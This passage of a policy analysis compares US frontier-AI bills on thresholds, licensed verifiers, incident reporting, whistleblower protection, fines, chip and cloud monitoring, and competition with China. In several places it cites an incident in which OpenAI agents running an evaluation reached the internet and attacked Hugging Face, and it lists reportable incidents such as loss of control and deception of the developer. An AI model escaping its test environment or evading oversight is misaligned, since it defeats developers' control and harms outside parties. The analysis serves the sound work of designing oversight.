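Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Oddly, the bill requires that official to consider gains in efficiency, which are the main reason to lower the computing threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold in response to such gains.

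A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, it buys 1.4 × 10^26, so larger models would fall outside the Kill Switch Act even as developers need less computation for the same ability. The Department of Homeland Security would update the bill's definitions every year, though.

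Leaving older abilities outside a rule matters more for some dangers than for others. A two-year-old hacking ability may do little damage if defenders have used the time to repair their systems. Help with a biological weapon could be nearly as dangerous two years later, because people can't be protected from a disease as easily as software can be repaired.

### Regulating companies instead of models

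Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating companies. The law would cover a developer once its total yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount. Its duties would then cover its activities as a whole, whichever model it was working on.

Some advocates of regulating AI companies rather than individual models argue that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and that the risks arise from much more than a single trained model. A system may combine several models with other software. A spy might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the software that monitors AI agents, before there is any finished model to review. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for officials to write rules for each one.

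The Hugging Face break-in supports rules that apply to the whole company, because the failures lay in how OpenAI isolated its agents and handled alerts. Under such rules, a duty to control internal testing would have applied whatever the model's size, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by training the model with slightly less computation.

Defenders of compute thresholds can object that spending is an even rougher measure of danger. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software that could never help anyone build a weapon, while a small company may copy a dangerous ability for a few million dollars. A developer could also lower its reported spending by paying a cloud provider in shares or moving research into a joint venture. The FRONTIER Act closes one gap by counting AI spending whether or not a company treats it as an expense in its accounts. But it also counts spending on security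 and evaluation, so a developer just below a tier could move into it by spending more on either.

Some powers have to apply to specific models, even in a system based on companies. An official who suspends a model must say which one, and a reviewer needs a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a role for rules about models within such a system. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers come close to this, but a developer enters them only after training a model above 10^26 operations. A spending test that was sufficient by itself would keep a developer covered even if efficiency gains brought all its new models below that threshold.

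### Newcomers, incumbents and capture

A rule that covers small developers can hurt competition more than one that exempts them, even though an exemption seems to favour them. A safety programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 10 percent at one with revenue of $100 million. A newcomer that had to pay might give up, leaving established developers with fewer rivals.

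An exemption ends suddenly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that first qualifies as very large would normally have 90 days to hire a verifier. A developer just below a threshold has a reason to delay a sale or project until it is ready to comply, while a rival just above the threshold is already paying to comply. Phasing in the duties and basing them partly on the danger a model poses would both help.

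Critics often describe calls for AI rules as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A leading AI developer could ask for a licence that it can easily afford but a newcomer cannot.

The charge that large AI companies want regulation to hold back smaller rivals fits an approval rule for all developers better than it fits the tiered bills, which put the heaviest duties on the large companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, would cover Anthropic but not its small rivals. Incumbents can still benefit without harming newcomers, and a company may gladly accept a moderate rule if it removes the chance of a stricter one. Anthropic's draft bill would stop every federal agency except Commerce from seeking to suspend a model, and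 would displace some state laws.

The risk grows if developers write the rules. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation that would bind all frontier developers under the supervision of a government agency. American stockbrokers already have such a body. Members would know the technology better than officials do, but the largest could make their own practices the standard for everyone. The article treats capture as one of the main objections and relies on the organisation's governance design and the supervising agency to prevent it. Appeals to the agency and then to federal court would help a newcomer that could afford them.

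Two questions help distinguish regulatory capture from an honest safeguard, no matter who writes the rule. The first is whether the rule makes leading developers do anything they do not already do, and the second is whether a careful newcomer could comply. A requirement to hire 100 security staff would probably fail the second test, while a requirement to protect model weights from a specified kind of attacker might pass both.

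### Open-weight models

A revenue test works poorly for open-weight models because developers often give them away. A company could publish a model as capable as a rival's paid one and earn far less than $500 million from it. The Kill Switch Act would then cover the paid model but not the free one, even though nobody can withdraw the free one after its release. If the open-weight developer did earn enough to be covered, it could not meet the bill's requirement to keep a way to shut the model down, at least for copies on other people's computers.

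The FRONTIER Act handles the publication of model weights better. If a developer previously sold a model only through an app, publishing the model's weights can count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a new report by the time it released the weights, but the report would not need anyone's approval.

The bill is less clear about companies that download a model and retrain it. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a large open-weight model has arguably "trained" a frontier model. If courts read it that way, thousands of small businesses could have to file reports with the Commerce Department. Otherwise, someone could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result without having to file a report.

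Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies an existing model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold spares ordinary businesses, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. A better test would be whether the change makes dangerous help easier to get.

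Exempting all open-weight models would give their developers an advantage over companies that sell access to theirs, and would leave out the releases that most need review. Reviewing every open-weight model would burden the developers of many harmless ones. The strength of the case for review depends on whether a model adds a dangerous ability to what people can already download.

### Queues and common deadlines

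Under an approval rule, the order in which officials review models can decide who sells first. If two developers finish in the same week and the only review team needs a month per model, the developer reviewed second must wait a month longer. By Gan's illustrative figures, it would lose little from that delay. It could lose much more if the queue lasted several months or if the first seller signed up most large customers.

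Drug regulators have dealt with a similar race. The first company to challenge a drug's patent with a generic version could win 180 days of protection from other generics, and some companies camped outside the FDA to file first. In 2003 the agency decided that companies filing on the same first day would share the protection.

AI regulators could likewise announce all decisions from one review round on the same day. But a developer with a harmless model would have to wait for the others, and a competitor could delay everyone by submitting late or answering slowly. Quarterly rounds with a firm closing date would prevent competitors from causing such delays, but developers would wait an average of six weeks for a review to start.

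A less burdensome option is to give each model's review the same time limit, starting when the developer submits a complete file. Rivals might still release at different times, but none would wait longer than the limit. The American AI Security Act would set it at 60 days, though the limit works only if there are enough reviewers. Officials should also review models in the order they were submitted, unless they publish a safety reason for changing it. Without that rule, a company on good terms with officials could skip the queue.

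### Orders written by capability

An order that names one model can leave equally dangerous models on sale. Anthropic said this happened with Fable 5 in June. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". An order based on capability would state the criterion and apply to every model that met it.

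Suppose a developer reports that its model can take over a hospital's network without help. The order could work as follows:

1. Commerce restricts that model's hacking functions for two weeks.
2. Officials turn the report into a test that any laboratory can run.
3. Every developer above a computing or spending threshold runs the test on its best models, with an official watching.
4. Any model that passes must have the same safeguards within the same number of days.
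5. Developers test later models before release, until Commerce lifts the order.

The developer that reported the danger would be the only one restricted for two weeks instead of several months, and its rivals could not gain by looking less carefully for dangers.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires each order to name its developer and model. The Secretary could serve similar orders on several developers at once, but Congress would need to write new wording before an order could also cover models nobody had yet identified.

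Other regulators already act on whole classes of product. In 2004 the FDA told the makers of all antidepressants to add the same warning about suicidal thoughts in young people, although the evidence differed from drug to drug. AI would be harder, because two models can show the same ability on a test while one has much better safeguards, so officials would have to test each model with and without them. A published test could also guide attackers, and developers might train their models to fail it without removing the ability. Officials could keep the exact tasks secret and change them often.

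Capability orders would still miss developers below the threshold for mandatory testing. If a small company's model might have the same ability, Commerce would need the power to call in that model individually.

### One national rule or a floor

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers that mainly require disclosure, so they do not let state officials hold back a model. The technology industry wants one national rule to replace such laws. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said differing state rules could be especially hard on smaller businesses, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

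CCIA's chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The savings estimate and the bill count cover every kind of AI law, so they are little help in estimating the cost of three laws for the largest developers.

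California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. Maldonado reports that New York at first added a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, but dropped both in March 2026 in favour of California's wording. Illinois also copied California's wording. The differences between their rules could still grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same threshold might count computation differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in the next.

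The June draft of the federal bill would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, said three years is "a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

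The FRONTIER Act of July is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. But a court could read "new" as sparing duties that already exist.

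The bill also leaves a gap, because its federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, while its limits on the states protect anyone who builds or trains an AI model. A developer that matched last year's best model with a ninth of the computation would have no federal duties under the bill, and no state could impose new duties on it in those three areas. Each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more developers would fall into this gap. The mid-sized developer in the earlier example would no longer be subject to California's strictest rules, and it would not be in the federal tier that requires a safety framework.

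Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace this with a federal floor, under which more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a law is more protective. If federal law requires a report within 72 hours and a state allows 15 days but covers smaller incidents, either law could be considered stricter. Congress could settle this by having the laws compared duty by duty instead of as a whole. A developer would then report large incidents within 72 hours and smaller ones within 15 days.

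Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own. He also argues that the president cannot displace state laws alone. The White House can still discourage states from passing them. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill, which used the same 10^26 threshold, was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate.

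For disclosure and incident reports, a floor is the better choice. A second report adds little work for a large developer, and states can respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked. But if states could delay releases, a single strict state could hold up a product that companies sell nationwide, and several states could demand conflicting safeguards. The July text would bar states from requiring their approval before release, but a floor without an exception might allow it. Congress could let states exceed the federal disclosure rules but give only one federal authority the power to review or suspend models, provided that authority's rules also covered the developers that a fixed threshold leaves out.

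## Inspection and penalties

A single federal authority can hold developers to a common rule only if it detects violations. Developers also need to know whether their rivals are complying, because a developer that suspects a rival of cheating has little reason to follow the rule itself.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give much of this work to independent verification organizations, private bodies that check how very large developers handle catastrophic risk. Under the bill's July text, an organization applying for a licence must disclose its funding, show that it is independent of the AI industry, and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

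A verifier can demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems, and its work covers internal use as well as release. The developer may impose security rules, but the verifier has to describe in its report any important limits on what it could examine. Reports are due at least every six months. If a verifier delivers one on 1 June, the process continues as follows:

1. The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a bad finding softened first.
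2. By 15 June the developer tells the verifier what it has done, or will do, about each recommendation.
3. Within seven days, so by 22 June at the latest, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By 1 July the developer sends this opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must say so within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September have no such legal duties.

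The bill requires a developer to respond to a verifier's recommendations but not to follow them, although Commerce's regulations could require that. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the earlier June draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. The July text has no such provision, so a serious but not imminent danger could remain for months after a verifier has found it.

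Competitors would learn only what the developer publishes, up to a month after officials learn it. Commerce could reassure them sooner by stating each month whether every developer had met its deadlines and made the recommended fixes. These statements would reveal few technical secrets.

### Who pays the verifier

Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and there is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt inspections. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, used to hire their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures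 were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, addresses part of this problem. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, evaluators would come from a Commerce Department registry and would have to report an imminent threat within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, but the pay could not depend on results. The FRONTIER Act applies the same pay rule to the auditors who check each year whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. It does not apply the rule to verifiers, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations.

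A ban on payment by results prevents outright bribes, but a verifier still wants to be hired again. Suppose it makes $5 million a year from one client, and a critical report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing that client for the next five years. The report then costs the verifier $12.5 million on average, even though no payment depended on a result. The market would also be very small. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the FRONTIER Act from the group Canary, counts roughly five companies in the top tier, so losing one client could mean losing a fifth of the market.

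The threat of losing its licence, however, gives a verifier a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. But officials would discover a missed problem only through a second inspection or an accident, and victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. That may expose a general decline in standards but probably not a single lenient report by a verifier.

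Congress could copy the Gujarat arrangement cheaply. Developers would pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would assign each developer a verifier and change the verifier every few years. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to test a verifier's findings.

### Tests that nobody has written

An honest verifier still needs a way to measure the danger. In its review of a plan OpenAI published in June, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. It also finds that the pool of qualified auditors the plan relies on "does not meaningfully exist today".

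The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which verifiers have the even harder task of judging whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In the earlier example of a release worth $1 billion that might do $200 billion in harm, the model would pass if the chance of disaster was 0.4 percent but fail if it was 0.6 percent, and no existing test can distinguish between those figures.

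A strict Under Secretary might therefore find every applicant's plan inadequate. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year after the first licence goes to a verifier that can take on clients, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. The bill's limits on new state rules apply without that delay. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws in this way before the federal system can work.

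Hadfield draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of tests. She thinks licensing would create a paying market for safety measurement and attract talent and investment, whereas today the best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on the access they can negotiate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues, in effect, that a private market makes sense when there are too many inspections for the government to handle. With about five frontier developers, government inspectors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. The government could combine the two approaches by choosing and paying private specialists while employing some inspectors of its own.

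### Incident reports

Officials can also require developers to report their own failures. Three bills would require this. One of them, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would also cover dangerous abilities that have not yet caused trouble, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

| Bill | What a developer must report | Deadline |
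|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, dangerous deception of the developer, or catastrophic harm | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at imminent risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous abilities, attempts to evade oversight, and theft of weights, among others | 7 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside testing | 15 days |

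The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet, which should not have been possible. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the bill to mean that any model that breaks out of its test environment has escaped control, so the developer must report it within 72 hours. On that reading, Commerce would have learned of the problem about six weeks before the attack. But the bill never defines "loss of control", so unless Congress adds a definition, a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that its staff had merely configured a network badly. The Kill Switch Act would have required no report, assuming its exemption for testing applied.

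An incident report is of limited use if officials cannot investigate further. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, but any further requirements depend on later regulations. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill gives officials no subpoenas and no power to investigate. That slightly overstates the problem, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident, but smaller frontier developers would face nothing similar. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials more power to investigate. Homeland Security could demand testimony and documents, and check compliance with an order through audits, data from the system or site visits. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep.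 Ted Lieu's office, explains that companies would also have to preserve records such as the model's weights for investigators.

For internal use that has not caused an incident, the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send Commerce a summary of the risks, normally every three months. A developer may finish using a model to build the next one before a summary is due. Developers also write the summaries themselves, so a summary can only be as good as the developer's monitoring. Competitors would see even less, because the reports are confidential and the Under Secretary would publish only combined, anonymous figures once a year.

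### Employees who speak up

A company can hide a model from officials much more easily than from its own engineers. Suppose 30 employees know that their employer is secretly using a suspended model, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^30 = 79 percent

If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking up to 1 percent, the chance that at least one does falls to 26 percent. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which isn't quite realistic, since one person's silence may encourage another's. But it shows that a small change in each person's willingness to speak up can have a large effect on the chance that anyone does.

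The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it does not protect employees who do so from being fired. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this omission odd, because the bill itself sets up the reporting channel. The June draft did protect whistleblowers, and Canary says a four-line amendment would restore its wording. California's SB 53 protects some AI safety staff. The Institute for Security and Technology considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of an AI law to write, because Congress can copy existing financial laws. But it warns that courts cannot enforce the protection well unless the law defines which risks employees may report.

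Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people who hold valuable shares in their employer. Securities law also gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the Securities and Exchange Commission collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. On the same terms, an employee whose evidence led to 45 days of fines at $10 million a day would receive at least $45 million. Rewards that large would also attract weak or malicious claims, so Commerce would need staff to screen them.

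### Records of large training runs

A large training run leaves traces outside the company, because it needs thousands of chips that somebody sold and a data centre that somebody may have rented out. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using these traces to check whether developers follow rules on training. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The system has three parts:

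- **Snapshots.** Each advanced chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights it is working on, in a form that an inspector can later examine.
- **Training records.** The developer keeps enough information about the run for the inspector to repeat parts of it and confirm that they produce the saved weights.
- **Chip tracking.** Inspectors follow chips from the factory so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

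Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a developer has a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2 percent, for a run above 10^26 operations. If inspectors check 150 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. If better methods let the developer train an equally capable model on only 2,200 chips two years later, inspectors would have to check nearly 1,400 chips to have the same chance of catching it.

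Shavit's system would need secure chip software and a complete register of chips, and no government appears to require either for this purpose. Cloud companies could introduce simpler checks sooner. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that these companies could verify their customers' identities, keep records of large jobs and report them to the government. A cloud company already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, even without looking at the customer's code. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department propose ways to automatically monitor AI hardware and cloud use.

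Cloud records are less useful for checking developers such as Google, Meta and xAI, which run their own data centres. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, but both have invested in Anthropic, so they might be reluctant to report it.

Neither system would reveal much about internal use. A model working for its own developer looks much like the same model answering customers when seen from outside. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to spot, because it consists largely of running a model on practice tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an ordinary evaluation, so a record of chip use would have shown nothing unusual. Officials need a verifier who can read the company's logs, or an employee willing to tell them, to find out what a model is doing inside a company.

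### When breaking the rule pays

A developer that considers only money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty (P in the two-developer game), which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day. The table compares the proposed fines with that daily figure. It includes Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061, which would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

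| Law or bill | Fine | Compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | 5.6% of a day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking reporting or verification duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | 0.6% |
| Kill Switch Act, defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | 11.2% |
| Kill Switch Act, other breaches | Up to $2 million a day | 1.1% |
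| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | At least 0.6% |
| S. 5061 | At least $100,000 a day | At least 0.06% |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of yearly turnover | About 11 days' revenue in total |

Revenue is not profit, so these percentages make the fines look weaker than they are. Suppose a suspended model brings in a tenth of the company's revenue and 40 percent of that is profit. Ignoring the order is then worth about $7 million a day. If the fine covers every day of the breach, the chance of getting caught has to exceed

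$7 million / $10 million = 70 percent

for the FRONTIER Act's maximum to deter the company, and 35 percent for the Kill Switch Act's. In the example of the 30 employees, protecting whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection from 26 to 79 percent, enough to make either fine work. S. 2938's minimum would not deter the company even if it was certain to get caught, although the bill states no maximum and a court could go higher.

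If the model instead brings in half the company's revenue, the company gains about $36 million a day by ignoring the order, which is more than the penalty under either the FRONTIER Act ($10 million) or the Kill Switch Act ($20 million).

The phrase "per violation" could change this considerably. If an order covered the release and internal use of three models, a court might count six violations a day, for a total of $60 million. American regulators have used such wording to threaten very large fines. Volkswagen fitted nearly 500,000 diesel cars sold in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests, and the maximum civil penalty was $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion in total. A large fine does little to deter a company that sees almost no chance of getting caught, which is presumably why Volkswagen cheated for years anyway. The first evidence against it came from university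 researchers who measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

A fine based on turnover can deter a large company without ruining a start-up. But the EU bases its maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year. A developer with revenue of $10 billion that year would face a maximum of $300 million, even if its revenue was now running at $65 billion a year.

Fines deter least when breaking the rules would give a developer a lead over competitors. In Gan's illustrative figures, a 45-day delay lowers a developer's chance of winning the race by about two percentage points. If the developer values winning at $1 trillion, the delay represents an expected loss of about $20 billion, while fines of $10 million a day over the same period would total $450 million. Secret internal use is also the hardest breach to detect, so a developer that believes it is racing for such a prize would have a strong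 financial reason to risk it.

The FRONTIER Act's fines for hiding an incident are also too low. Hiding one for 45 days would cost up to $45 million, while a 45-day suspension of the model that brings in half the company's revenue would cost about $1.6 billion in profit. If the company could fix the fault in that time, it would expect to save money by hiding the incident whenever it thought reporting carried more than a 3 percent chance of suspension, even if it was certain to be caught later. Congress could raise the fine for concealment and be more lenient with developers that report promptly. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that people in aviation who promptly report their own near misses usually escape discipline.

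### Court orders and prison

Selling a suspended model to the public would be hard to hide. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could go to court as soon as a developer tried, and the judge would have to order the developer to comply. Defying that order would be contempt of court, for which judges can keep raising the fine until the company obeys. A developer that openly defied an emergency order therefore probably could not keep selling the model and paying fines out of the profits for long.

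Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. Executives would have to serve these sentences themselves, whereas a company can pay a fine with its shareholders' money. The threat of prison should also make secret breaches harder to organise, because every engineer who knowingly helps takes a personal risk. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person acted wilfully. That may be fairly easy if the person had read the order, and much harder if a manager had deliberately avoided asking what a model was doing.

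These criminal penalties apply only to emergency orders, so a developer that ignored its verifier or missed a reporting deadline would face only civil fines under the bill. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to the government, which covers a knowingly false report but not ordinary carelessness.

Congress could also let courts take away what a developer gained by ordering it to delete a model it had trained illegally, along with any later models built from it. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar penalty in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms built with customers' pictures without proper consent. The penalty would grow with the developer's gain from the breach, and nobody would have to estimate that gain. Deletion could not remove what the developer's researchers had learned, and it would be no use for an open-weight model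 that others had already downloaded.

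## Foreign developers and the objection that rivals abroad will not stop

Fines, prison sentences and orders to delete a model work only on people and companies within reach of a country's courts. An American law could stop OpenAI from training a model, but it could not stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from training one in China.

### The argument against stopping alone

Even if AI is as dangerous as supporters of a pause believe, if American developers stop and Chinese ones carry on, the dangerous system still gets built, perhaps a few months later and out of sight of American officials. The Chinese government could then use it for espionage or war against a country that had given up its means of responding. The United States would have lost its lead and gained only a short delay. The argument gets stronger the more seriously one takes AI, because a country can safely fall slightly behind in an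 ordinary product but not in a technology that might decide wars.

In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked, if the United States paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has insisted regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Some supporters of regulation partly agree, including Dario Amodei, who rejects a complete halt in part because he fears authoritarian states.

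Chinese developers are outside American law. How much that matters depends on how far behind American developers they are, how much a given rule slows the Americans, and whether anything can slow the Chinese developers too.

### The size of the lead

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. In an earlier comparison, from January 2026, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

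These figures compare only models that outsiders can test. Developers in either country may be using better models internally. A developer can also train its model to do well on public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A four-month lag means that the follower has reached the level the leader had four months ago, but the follower will not necessarily catch up in four months, because the leader keeps improving.

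Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A pause is hardest to argue for when the lead is a few months, because a country several years ahead could pause with little risk of losing its lead, and a country with no lead would have none to lose.

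### What a 60-day review would cost

The longest review under the American AI Security Act lasts 60 days, or about two months. If it stopped American development for that long, the remaining lead would be

lead afterwards = L − D × p

where L is the lead in months before the review, D is the number of months that American development stops, and p is the speed at which Chinese developers keep working, as a share of their normal speed. With a four-month lead and Chinese developers at full speed, the result is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 months, so one review uses up half the lead. With a seven-month lead, five months remain.

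But the act delays only release, not training or internal use, so D is close to zero. Customers would get the American model two months ahead of its Chinese equivalent instead of four, but the lead in development would hardly change. The delay would not build up either, because if every model reaches customers two months late, the interval between releases stays the same. If a rule instead stopped all development during each review, two reviews in a year would use up the whole four-month lead.

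Chinese developers may also depend on American releases, in which case a review that delays a release would delay them too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Suppose a Chinese developer needs four months with an American model to match it. If the American company releases the model as soon as it is finished, its lead is four months. If a review delays the release by two months, its lead is six months, counted from the day the model was finished.

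| During each 60-day review | Lead after one review | Lead after two in a year |
|---|---|---|
| American development stops, Chinese developers keep their pace | 2 months | None |
| American development stops, Chinese developers work at half speed | 3 months | 2 months |
| Only release stops, Chinese developers work independently | 4 months | 4 months |
| Only release stops, Chinese developers depend entirely on released models | 6 months | 6 months |

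The last case is an extreme. Anthropic has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, and DeepSeek has published training methods that American researchers later studied. Nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese progress comes from distillation. A delayed release also costs the American developer revenue that it would have spent on chips, which could slow work on its later models a little. Still, the claim that a 60-day review would give away half the American lead rests on assumptions that do not match the bill it is used against.

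Other powers could use up more of the country's lead. A six-month moratorium on training would use up all of a four-month lead and most of a seven-month one. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also last longer than four months (135 days or more), but it would normally stop only one developer. The other American companies are rarely more than a few months behind the leader, so the country's lead would shrink only by the leader's margin over the next-best American company.

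### Spending the lead on safety

A developer that is four months ahead of its rivals can spend two months on safety work and still finish first. On this view, a lead gives a developer time to be careful, and never using that time wastes the lead. But a lead can run out. If the developer uses two months of it on one model, it starts the next only two months ahead, unless it can work faster than its rivals in between.

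The exchange works best for hacking. Suppose an American model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and a Chinese developer working independently will have a similar model in four months. If the American developer releases its model at once, attackers get it on the same day as the hospitals. If security teams get it on the first day of a 60-day review, they have it two months before the public and four months before the Chinese model exists. That would put the lead to much the same purpose Bessent gives for having one. A review would do far less to protect against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because that help stays dangerous for longer.

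Another weakness of the objection is that some of the danger depends on who builds the model. An American developer will probably be the first to build a model with a dangerous new ability, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any Chinese involvement. A rule that prevents such an accident does some good even if a Chinese laboratory later has a similar one. Gan found that the risk falls even when only one developer nearly stops, which supports this point. But that finding assumes that a catastrophe is equally bad wherever it starts, and officials who fear defeat by China would not accept that.

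### Restricting China's chips

The United States can also try to slow Chinese developers directly by limiting the chips they can buy. If restrictions halved the computing power available to a Chinese company, a three-month training run would take six months. That three-month delay is longer than any a 60-day review could cause. The company might train a smaller model or find more efficient methods, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

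American policy has not consistently aimed at this. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If all of Tencent's were H200s, which calculate about as fast as the H100, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under three weeks. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, the administration, which objects to a short review for fear of losing the lead, was prepared to sell chips that might have reduced that lead by more than a review would.

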